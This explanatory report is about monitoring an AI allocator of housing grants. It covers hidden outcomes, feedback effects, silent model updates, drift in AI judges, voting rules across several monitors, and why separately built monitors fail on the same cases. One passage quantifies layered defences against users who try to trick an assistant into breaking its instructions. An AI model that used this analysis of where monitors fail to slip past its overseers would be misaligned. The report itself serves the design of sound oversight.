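### Outcomes that nobody observes

Many outcomes never reach the monitor because they exist in the data only for people who received a certain decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains these *selective labels* with the example of pretrial release, where a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. It also cites findings that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate the algorithms are for all applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that accepts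 only people with one characteristic, all of whom turn out well, so the data contain no failures and no information about anyone else.

The city will not find its wrongful refusals this way if it follows up only the households it pays. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come about. The city could uncover a hidden outcome, such as whether a refused household still has a home, by contacting the household. But nobody can observe whether a grant would have saved that home, because the grant was never made.

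People can also re-examine a random sample of the cases an AI system has closed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI classed as normal. Suppose the city refuses 2,000 applications a month and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Caseworkers who reread 200 refusals chosen at random would find about five wrongful ones, if they recognised them all. If they found ten, wrongful refusals might have doubled, but they would find ten or more in about one month in 30 even if the rate had not changed. Applying CUSUM to these monthly counts would help the city detect a smaller rise.

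### Decisions that change the outcomes

An allocator's decisions can also change the outcomes that the city later uses to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 households as likely to lose their homes without a grant, and 80 of them would. The city pays all 100, and the grants save 60 of those 80 homes. Three months later, only 20 households have lost their homes, so the allocator appears to have been right in 20% of cases instead of 80%.

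*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond to a prediction with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure may never fall, and the model seems to overestimate risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect with a model whose true performance stayed constant. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. A monitor that relied on this measure would report drift where there was none, and the hospital might abandon a model that was helping patients.

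One remedy is to withhold the model's predictions for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them, but this may deprive those patients of useful care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the interventions prevented and add these back. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. In the city, adding the 60 saved homes to the 20 lost ones gives the correct 80, but the city would need a good estimate of how many homes the grants save. That requires data on everything that affects both who receives a grant and who loses a home, and nobody can fully verify that the data are complete. Results for households the allocator didn't flag need no correction, as long as the allocator affects people only through its flags.

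Feedback can also hide harm. Suppose the allocator predicts that households with old rent debts will lose their homes even with a grant, so the city refuses them. Many then lose their homes, and the predictions appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that cause harm in this way while their measured performance stays the same. It also finds that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases, this can be a sign that using it has helped. Accuracy on observed outcomes is therefore a poor measure of drift unless the monitor also accounts for how people acted on the predictions.

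### Unannounced changes to AI models

If the allocator runs on a model from an outside company, the city may not know when the model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months by sending each one the letter "x" and recording the probabilities it gave for the next piece of text. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. They could not confirm the changes or determine their causes, because two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply.

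This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per model, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of additional training. But it shows only that a model has changed, and the change may not affect any grant. It also compares each day with the day before, so it could miss a slow change, as the monthly baseline could. To find out whether decisions have changed, the city would still have to rerun its old applications.

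The supplier's documents can't replace this test. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none let outsiders verify that the model in use was the one described in its safety evaluations. All nine offered dated or versioned model names. But some general names point to newer models over time, and only two providers published a central list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. A city that uses a general name may therefore get a new allocator without any change to its own software.

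Systems of several AI agents might also drift without an update. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but the workflows were simulated, so this is weak evidence about agents in real use.

### Drift in the monitor

An AI monitor can change in the same ways as an AI allocator. If its scores for the allocator's decisions fall, the decisions may have got worse or the monitor may have become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates these explanations with an *anchor set*, a collection of cases that people have already scored. The monitor regularly rescores these cases. The cases and the human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the human and AI scores must come from the monitor.

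Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with 200 anchor cases, and replaced the AI judge with a different model partway through. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 runs on a second dataset of text summaries. It never wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot or the summariser, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacted only to falling scores. In a harder test on the chatbot answers, Li instructed the judge to be stricter, and the method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Its accuracy depended heavily on the size of the anchor set and how often the judge rescored it. In a test with an artificial shift towards harsher scores, 50 anchor cases and less frequent rescoring, the method attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

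Li also tried the common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test, with a 5% error rate, after every new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams with no change. Li's own method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the probability that the initial stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10%, however often anyone checks. Li requires a larger gain before raising an alarm because the method places several bets at once. CUSUM has no such limit and will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

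Once the city knows that its monitor has changed, it has to decide what to do with the new scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgements by AI models, recommends adjusting the scores only if the new version is uniformly stricter or more lenient. If the new version ranks cases in a different order, it should rescore the old cases, and if it can no longer tell good cases from bad, the city should not use it. A newer version is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive AI judges from two model families on four datasets and found that only one upgrade, from a very small model to a somewhat larger one, brought a robust improvement.

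A monitor can also become less reliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed AI judge that agrees less and less with people because the cases it judges have changed. An anchor set can't detect this, because its cases stay the same. If many applicants start earning irregular income from delivery apps, a monitor could misjudge most of their files and still score every old anchor case correctly. The city would notice only if it kept asking people to judge a sample of new cases.

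## How much do extra monitors help if they fail independently?

Once people have judged a sample of decisions, the city can estimate how often each monitor misses a wrong decision and how often it flags a right one. If the monitors fail independently, the city can use these two rates to calculate how several would perform together. Depending on the voting rule, going from one monitor to three can cut false alarms from 198 a month to 12 or raise them to 582.

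### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that a single flag is enough to raise an alarm. Monitor A misses 10 of the month's 100 wrong decisions. Monitor B misses 10% of those ten, which leaves one, and monitor C misses 10% of what is left. On average 0.1 wrong decisions a month get past all three, or about one every ten months. The *joint miss rate*, the share of wrong decisions that every monitor misses, is the product of the separate miss rates:

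joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The miss rates don't have to be equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an illustrative calculation for an AI assistant whose users try to trick it into breaking its instructions. The model itself fails to refuse 40% of these attempts, a filter on requests misses 30%, and a filter on answers misses 50%. Together they let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. A layer that cannot detect a problem has a miss rate of 100% and leaves the product unchanged. In the same calculation, these three layers stop none of the attempts to retrieve documents the user isn't allowed to read, while a separate access check on each document stops 98%.

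False alarms, however, increase with each added monitor. A right decision avoids an alarm only if every monitor passes it. With three monitors, the probability of that is 0.98³, or about 94.1%, and the other 5.9% of right decisions produce 582 false alarms a month. Adding monitor B catches 9 more wrong decisions and raises 194 more false alarms, while adding monitor C catches only 0.9 more wrong decisions and raises 190 more false alarms.

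### Requiring more than one flag

The city can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring at least k of its n monitors to flag a decision. The probability of an alarm is then

P(at least k of n flag) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here q is the probability that one monitor flags the decision, which is 0.9 for a wrong decision and 0.02 for a right one. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n.

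Under "two of three", a right decision causes a false alarm if at least two monitors flag it. The probability that exactly two flag it is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.001176, and the probability that all three do is 0.02³ = 0.000008. Multiplying the sum by the 9,900 right decisions gives about 12 false alarms. A wrong decision gets through if at least two monitors miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 of the 100 wrong decisions.

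| Rule | Misses per month | False alarms per month | All alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 | 198 | 288 |
| Any one of two | 1 | 392 | 491 |
| Both of two | 19 | 4 | 85 |
| Any one of three | 0.1 | 582 | 682 |
| Two of three | 2.8 | 12 | 109 |
| All three | 27 | 0.1 | 73 |
| Two of four | 0.4 | 23 | 123 |
| Three of five | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 |

With a fixed set of monitors, requiring more flags to raise an alarm can only remove alarms, some false and some correct, because every decision with three flags also has two. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes the same trade-off for committees that approve projects. If a committee requires more votes for approval, it accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

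Extra monitors can reduce both kinds of error if the city also adjusts how many must agree. "Two of three" is better than one monitor, and "three of five" is better than "two of three". Sah and Stiglitz point out that if evaluations cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions this way.

Evaluations take resources, but not every monitor has to read every file. Under "all three", B needs to read only the 288 files that A flagged, and C only the 85 that both A and B flagged. This gives the same verdicts with about 10,400 readings instead of 30,000. Under "two of three", C needs to read only the 406 files on which A and B disagree. "Any one of three" saves very little, because B and C still have to read nearly everything that A passed.

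### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

To choose between the rules, the city can sort a month's decisions by how many of three monitors flag them:

| Flags | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Right decisions for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9,318 | about 93,000 |
| One | 2.7 | 570.5 | 211 |
| Two | 24.3 | 11.6 | 0.48 |
| Three | 72.9 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

Lowering the threshold from two flags to one adds 211 false alarms for every extra wrong decision caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 211 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the threshold from two flags to three is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about twice as bad as a miss. Between these limits, "two of three" is the best rule, so the city can often choose without knowing precisely how bad each error is.

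Suppose a miss costs £3,000 on average. If an alarm only sends the file to a caseworker, a false alarm might cost £5 of staff time. The ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is then 600, and the city should use "any one of three". If an alarm stops a grant, a false alarm might cost a household £1,000. The ratio is then 3, and the city should use "two of three", even though the monitors and their verdicts are the same.

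The best rule also depends on how common wrong decisions are. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine this with the costs in a single number, κ. In the city's case:

κ = (wrong decisions ÷ right decisions) × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

When the cost ratio κ is lower, more flags should be required before an alarm. If the allocator improved and made only 10 wrong decisions a month, both limits would rise about tenfold. In that case, a city that stops grants automatically and has a cost ratio of 3 should require all three flags.

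Li and Hai tested how much the threshold matters with 28 language models, which voted on whether to approve factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and tested the voting rules on the other half, using five values of κ. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, on a scale where rejecting everything scores 100. Choosing the threshold by cost, on the assumption that the models erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for shared errors reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, but a well-chosen threshold did not make up for weak judges.

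Counting votes also works badly when monitors differ in quality. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that majority voting is optimal only under restrictive conditions, including equal reliability. Suppose monitor A misses 1% of wrong decisions and flags 0.1% of right ones, while B and C each miss 40% and flag 10%. Each verdict multiplies the odds that a decision is wrong by the probability of that verdict on a wrong decision, divided by its probability on a right one. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001 = 990, and a flag from B or C multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the odds are about 275 to 1 that a decision is right when B and C flag it and A passes it, and about 2 to 1 that it is wrong when only A flags it. A two-of-three rule would raise an alarm about the first decision and ignore the second. The city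 should instead give A's verdict more weight.

### When people cannot read every alarm

At ten minutes a file, "any one of three" gives caseworkers 114 hours of reading a month, and "two of three" gives them 18. Suppose they have 48 hours a month, enough to read the 288 files that one monitor would flag, and that they recognise every wrong decision they read. With one monitor, they would find 90 wrong decisions. With "any one of three", they would have time to read only 42% of the flagged files. If they took those files in random order, they would find about 42 wrong decisions, fewer than half as many as with one monitor.

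If the caseworkers instead read the files with the most flags first, they would find about 98 wrong decisions in the same 48 hours. The 109 files with two or three flags contain 97 of the wrong decisions, and the caseworkers would spend the remaining time on files with one flag. The number of flags is therefore useful for ordering the review as well as for deciding whether to raise an alarm.

### Alerting people and blocking automatically

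The city could use different thresholds for different actions, sending files with one or two flags to a caseworker and automatically holding decisions with three. It would then hold 73 decisions a month, and only about one correct decision a year would be among them. The 36 files a month with two flags would go to the front of the caseworkers' queue. About a third of those decisions are correct, so holding them all automatically would affect about 12 households a month without good reason.

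HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions can also be described as a voting rule. HMRC dropped the payroll check after its pilot, in effect moving from a rule that required two monitors to agree to one that relied on a single monitor. Staff suspended payments at once, so a flag had much the same effect as an automatic block.

A second monitor like the city's would have cleared 98% of the eligible claimants whom the first had flagged. The payroll check was much weaker. The simplified version that HMRC reinstated cleared at most 38% of the claimants whom HMRC eventually confirmed as eligible, because many eligible parents have no payroll job. Requiring two flags prevents few false alarms if one of the monitors flags most of the correct decisions it checks.

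The harm from wrongly stopping a payment also depends on how long it takes to put right. BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC had confirmed just over 3,600 claimants as eligible by the end of October 2025, so most of the roughly 14,000 eligible claimants waited longer. Wrongful suspensions also create work that a count of files misses. The National Audit Office found that HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during the first rollout, almost one for every enquiry.

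### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Engineers face the same choice when they design systems that shut down a plant if sensors detect danger. A sensor can fail to respond to a real danger, or it can cause a false shutdown, known as a *spurious trip*. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by an engineering consultancy, compares four arrangements:

| Sensors that must signal danger | Failures to shut down when needed | False shutdowns compared with one sensor |
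|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.14% | 2 times as many |
| Both of two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Two of three | 0.43% | about 1/500 |

Kenexis recommends one sensor if it provides enough safety and causes few enough false shutdowns. "Either of two" suits a plant that needs more safety and can tolerate more false shutdowns. "Both of two" suits a plant with modest safety requirements where false shutdowns are the main problem. "Two of three" costs the most but is popular where a plant needs high safety and cannot accept the false shutdowns of "either of two".

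False shutdowns also affect safety. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, and that each restart is another opportunity for human error. The international standard IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns, but Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement. Sometimes the safety action itself is dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving.

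The table also shows that the product rule can underestimate the failure rate. Squaring 3.3% gives 0.11%, but the rate for "either of two" is 0.14%. Ye's formulas give the higher figure because they average over the time between inspections. A sensor with a hidden fault stays broken until someone inspects it, so both sensors are most likely to be broken shortly before an inspection. The city's monitors could likewise all become less reliable between updates.

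Testing is another reason to add monitors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) explains why some reactors shut down when two of four channels signal danger, rather than two of three. To test one channel in a two-of-three system, staff set it to signal danger, so a signal from either of the other two will shut down the reactor. With four channels, staff can bypass the one being tested and still require signals from two of the remaining three.

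The city faces the same problem whenever one of its three monitors is out of service. If it counts the missing verdict as a flag, one flag from either remaining monitor is enough to meet the two-of-three rule, and false alarms rise from 12 a month to 392. If it counts the missing verdict as a pass, both remaining monitors must flag a decision, and misses rise from 2.8 to 19. A fourth monitor would let the city update or retest one without either increase.

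The city must also decide which flags count together. In the reactor that the NRC manual describes, two channels must detect a problem with the same measurement, such as low pressure, to cause a shutdown. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes another type of reactor, which can shut down when one channel signals high pressure and the other signals a problem with a different measurement. If one monitor flags a household's income and another flags its address, counting the two flags together will catch more wrong decisions but also raise more false alarms.

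### The condition behind the figures

The k-of-n formula holds only if each monitor has the same error rate regardless of what the others have done. Adams states in *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a NASA note, that the formula does not address common cause failure. Reactor designers work hard to keep channels independent. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) describes separate sensors, wiring routes, equipment racks and power sources for each channel.

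The city's figures likewise hold only if its monitors are independent in both their misses and their false alarms. If all three monitors missed the same 10 wrong decisions and flagged the same 198 right ones, every voting rule would give the same result as a single monitor.

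## Why do separately built monitors fail on the same cases?

If two companies build monitors for the city's housing grants without ever speaking to each other, the monitors are still likely to miss the same wrong decisions more often than they would if their errors were independent. Some wrong decisions are hard for anyone to spot, and the companies probably rely on some of the same data, rules and tools.

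### Measuring how far two monitors fail together

The joint miss rate of two monitors depends on their separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their misses, ρ:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule for independent monitors. The second term, the *covariance*, corrects it. It is positive if the monitors tend to miss the same decisions and negative if they tend to miss different ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write the probability that two programs fail together in the same form.

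For two monitors that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Wrong decisions that both miss per month |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.64 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 |

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every decision that both monitors miss counts toward each monitor's own miss rate. If monitor A misses 10% of decisions and monitor B misses 2%, the joint rate is at most 2%. At that maximum, A catches nothing that B misses, even though ρ is only about 0.43.

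The same correlation also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. With ρ at 0.1, two monitors that each miss 10% have a joint miss rate not quite double what independence predicts. If each misses 1%, the joint rate is about eleven times the prediction, 0.11% instead of 0.01%.

With three monitors, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all three fail together. If every pair has two missed decisions in common, all three monitors may miss the same two, or there may be no decision that all three miss. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted for a related reason that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together. The probability of a common error probably varies from one input to the next, and they built their model on that variation.

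### Some cases are hard for everyone

Imagine that many companies build monitors for the same scheme without communicating. The *difficulty* of a wrong decision x, written θ(x), is the share of those monitors that would miss it. If the city picks two of the monitors at random, the probability that both miss x is θ(x)², so for any one decision the two are independent. But the city doesn't know in advance how difficult the next wrong decision will be. Over all wrong decisions, the joint miss rate is

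average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If some wrong decisions are more difficult to catch than others, the variance is positive, and the monitors miss more decisions together than the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately developed programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in use. Keeping the builders apart cannot change this, because the model already assumes that they don't influence one another.

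Suppose that 90 of the city's 100 wrong decisions are easy to spot, and a monitor misses each with a probability of 2%. The other ten concern households with several irregular incomes and a tenancy in a relative's name, and a monitor misses each of those with a probability of 82%. On average, a single monitor then misses 1.8 easy decisions and 8.2 hard ones, or 10 in all. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, additional monitors have this effect:

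| Monitors | Easy decisions that all miss | Hard decisions that all miss | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 8.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 0.04 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Three | 0.001 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Ten | about 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.00000001 |

A wrong decision that monitor A misses is more likely to be a hard one. Only 10% of all wrong decisions are hard, but 82% of those that A misses are. Monitor B misses 82% of hard wrong decisions and 2% of the rest, so the probability that it also misses a decision A missed is 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02, or about 68%, compared with 10% for wrong decisions overall. The correlation between the two monitors' misses is 0.64.

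The consequences are worse for majority voting. Under "two of three", a hard decision has a 91% chance of getting through, compared with 82% for one monitor, because voting follows the majority and most verdicts on these decisions are wrong. Of the 100 wrong decisions each month, "two of three" misses 9.3, compared with 10 for one monitor and 2.8 if the three were independent. The rule could still be worth using to prevent false alarms, but it would catch very few additional errors.

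The city can't estimate these difficulties from its own monitors. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating the difficulty of a case takes many independently developed programs, and a real project has only a few. They advise measuring how often the particular programs fail together instead of assuming a level of dependence. The city can do this by running its monitors on decisions whose correct answers it knows and counting the cases they miss together.

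### Choosing monitors that find different cases hard

The outlook improves if the builders use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed in deliberately different ways, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The joint miss rate of a monitor built by method A and one built by method B is

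joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

This covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose monitor B uses bank records and catches nearly all of the ten irregular-income cases that A often misses, but often misses ten others in which a household has concealed a second home. Each monitor misses 82% of its own ten hard cases and 2% of everything else, so each still misses 10% overall. The expected number of cases that both miss each month is about 0.16 among A's hard cases, 0.16 among B's and 0.03 among the remaining 80. The total is 0.36 a month, fewer than the one a month for independent monitors.

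Littlewood and colleagues warn that this result may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, because designers of real systems have no good way to show in advance that the covariance is negative. They report one set of experimental programs in which it was negative, but describe the case as rather contrived. A weaker result is more useful in practice. If two methods are equally reliable on average but differ in how likely they are to fail on particular cases, a pair with one monitor of each kind will do better on average than two of the same kind, even if the covariance is positive. By the same reasoning, a city with five monitors and three equally good methods should use two methods twice and the third once, rather than one method three times.

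Both recommendations assume that one flag is enough to raise an alarm. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct examples in which mixing methods makes the system worse under majority voting.

A second monitor's difference from A also has to be weighed against how well it catches wrong decisions. If a monitor missed 70% of wrong decisions purely at random, its misses would be independent of A's, but the two would still both miss 7 wrong decisions a month. That is slightly more than the 6.8 that two monitors of A's kind both miss.

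### The floor under identical monitors

For copies of the same component, reliability engineers often use a simpler model. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause affecting every copy at once. If each of n identical monitors has a miss rate of p, and their other misses are independent, then approximately

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as the city adds copies, but the first doesn't change, so the joint miss rate can't fall below βp. If the miss rate and β are both 10%, the floor is 1%, or one missed wrong decision a month. Two copies together miss 1.8 a month, three miss 1.07 and ten still miss 1. If β is 50% instead, the floor is five a month.

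When components are reliable, common causes can account for most system failures even if β is small. In the Kenexis comparison of shutdown systems, a single sensor fails 3.3% of the time, and a pair in which either sensor can trigger a shutdown fails 0.14% of the time, which fits a calculation without common causes. If 10% of each sensor's failures had a common cause, those shared failures alone would make the pair fail 0.33% of the time.

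The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every copy, so adding copies never helps against it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each new monitor built by a different company has some chance of catching a hard case, so the chance that every monitor misses it falls slowly. The right model for the city depends on what it buys. If it runs three copies of one program on the same files, a fault in the program will normally affect all three, and β for such faults is close to 100%. The extra copies then protect only against problems such as a broken server.

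### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the early 1980s, many engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. *N-version programming*, which runs several such programs and takes a majority vote, was already in use or under consideration for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

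Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, so that the test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

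The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result was so far beyond that threshold that chance is an implausible explanation.

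Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that several programmers had independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same answer as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the programs used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed neither fault to the specification. The shared faults also involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom doesn't explain them.

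Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis suggested that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

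In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Their students had tested the programs before the acceptance test, which was only meant to ensure that the programs were suitable for the experiment. The UCLA program in the same language had 1,288 lines and Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554, so both were small by industrial standards. They also argued that UCLA's longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed algorithms and data structures.

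Their most important point was that two programs can fail on the same case because of faults that look unrelated in the code, so finding few identical faults doesn't show that the programs fail independently. The UCLA experiment had not tested independence. A later NASA experiment did, using a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it. According to the reply, that experiment also found that failures were not independent.

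The critics were right that an experiment with students and one small problem cannot show how often industrial programs fail together. Knight and Leveson had said so themselves and limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. But nobody had shown that better development practices would make programs fail independently, and designers who relied on independence needed that evidence.

### Better on average, but by less than the product rule predicts

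Rejecting the assumption that separately built programs fail independently does not mean rejecting diversity. Knight and Leveson's reply lists average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three in several experiments. In one of these, the NASA experiment described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program.

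| Experiment | One program fails | Group of three fails | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 18 times |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.6% | 0.02% | about 30 times |
| UCLA (Kelly), 18 programs | 27% | 20% | about 1.4 times |

If the programs in the first row had failed independently, groups of three would have had a failure rate of roughly one in a million, a reduction of over 600 times. The actual benefit was large but far smaller than the product rule predicted. The small benefit in the last row may partly reflect the choice of test cases, which Knight and Leveson thought might have been deliberately difficult, because majority voting does little on cases that most programs get wrong.

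Littlewood and colleagues found that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions, and sometimes much more so. In one experiment with two versions, the second masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. Averages can mislead a buyer, however, because some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

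These experiments also don't show whether building a second version is a better use of money than improving the first. Testing one version has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Once a monitor is fairly good, building a different one may therefore catch more errors for the same money.

### One flight plan, two shutdowns

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, which runs air traffic control for aircraft en route over the UK. The system had a primary and a backup in separate equipment rooms, each with its own power supply and data feed. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that both ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

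The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had converted it to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The plan arrived at 08:32, and the primary system began to work out which part of the route crossed UK airspace.

The software found the entry point correctly and then looked for an exit point. It accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK. The software accepted the match and produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it.

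Such a route made no sense, so the primary system disconnected itself to keep bad data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. Restarting the system didn't help because the message queue deleted a plan only after the system had finished processing it. Each time the connection came back, the queue sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown. More than four hours after the failure began, NATS engineers contacted the manufacturer, whose staff traced the problem to a message that kept returning. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, although it caused no safety incidents.

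By then the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans. That record was good evidence that failures were rare, but not that the backup would work when the primary failed. NATS found that at least six features of a plan had to coincide to cause the shutdown. Once they did, both systems were certain to fail, because the plan was equally difficult for both to process.

The backup was mainly a defence against hardware faults, and running different software on it would have been expensive. NATS used such software diversity for more safety-critical systems such as radar, but neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used it for flight plans. A cheaper precaution was to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary, and the manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have done this. NATS objected that the software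 could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, so setting one aside and continuing might have been unsafe. The review panel still concluded that the system should have had a better way to isolate such data, such as quarantine.

### What separate monitors can have in common

The causes of common failures fall into five groups, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the others:

| Common cause | How it could affect the city's monitors | A difference that would help |
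|---|---|---|
| Data | Both accept the same forged payslip | One obtains income figures from the employer |
| Specification | Both follow a guide that wrongly counts income before tax | A second team derives its tests from the law |
| Method or base model | Both use the same AI model to read files | One applies written rules or uses a different technique |
| Infrastructure | Both receive files through a queue that drops attachments | One collects files directly from the archive |
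| Institution | One manager under pressure to cut costs sets both thresholds | An outside auditor sets one of them |

Shared data can make monitors fail together even if they have nothing else in common. In Zanolini's payment experiment, the source that the models read mattered more than which company had built them. In the flight-planning failure, by contrast, the shared data were valid, and the software that read them was at fault. Monitors that use different sources can still fail together. Littlewood and colleagues explain that an aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed by different physical principles, which makes the sensors less likely to fail together. However, the designers of the two programs that process the readings could still make mistakes on the same cases.

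An error in a shared *specification* is harder to notice because two monitors that follow the same wrong rule will agree with each other. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment with specifications in three different languages, all written by one person, so the same misunderstanding could have entered every version. Another project compared two independent specifications mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. The comparison exposed faults while they were still easy to correct.

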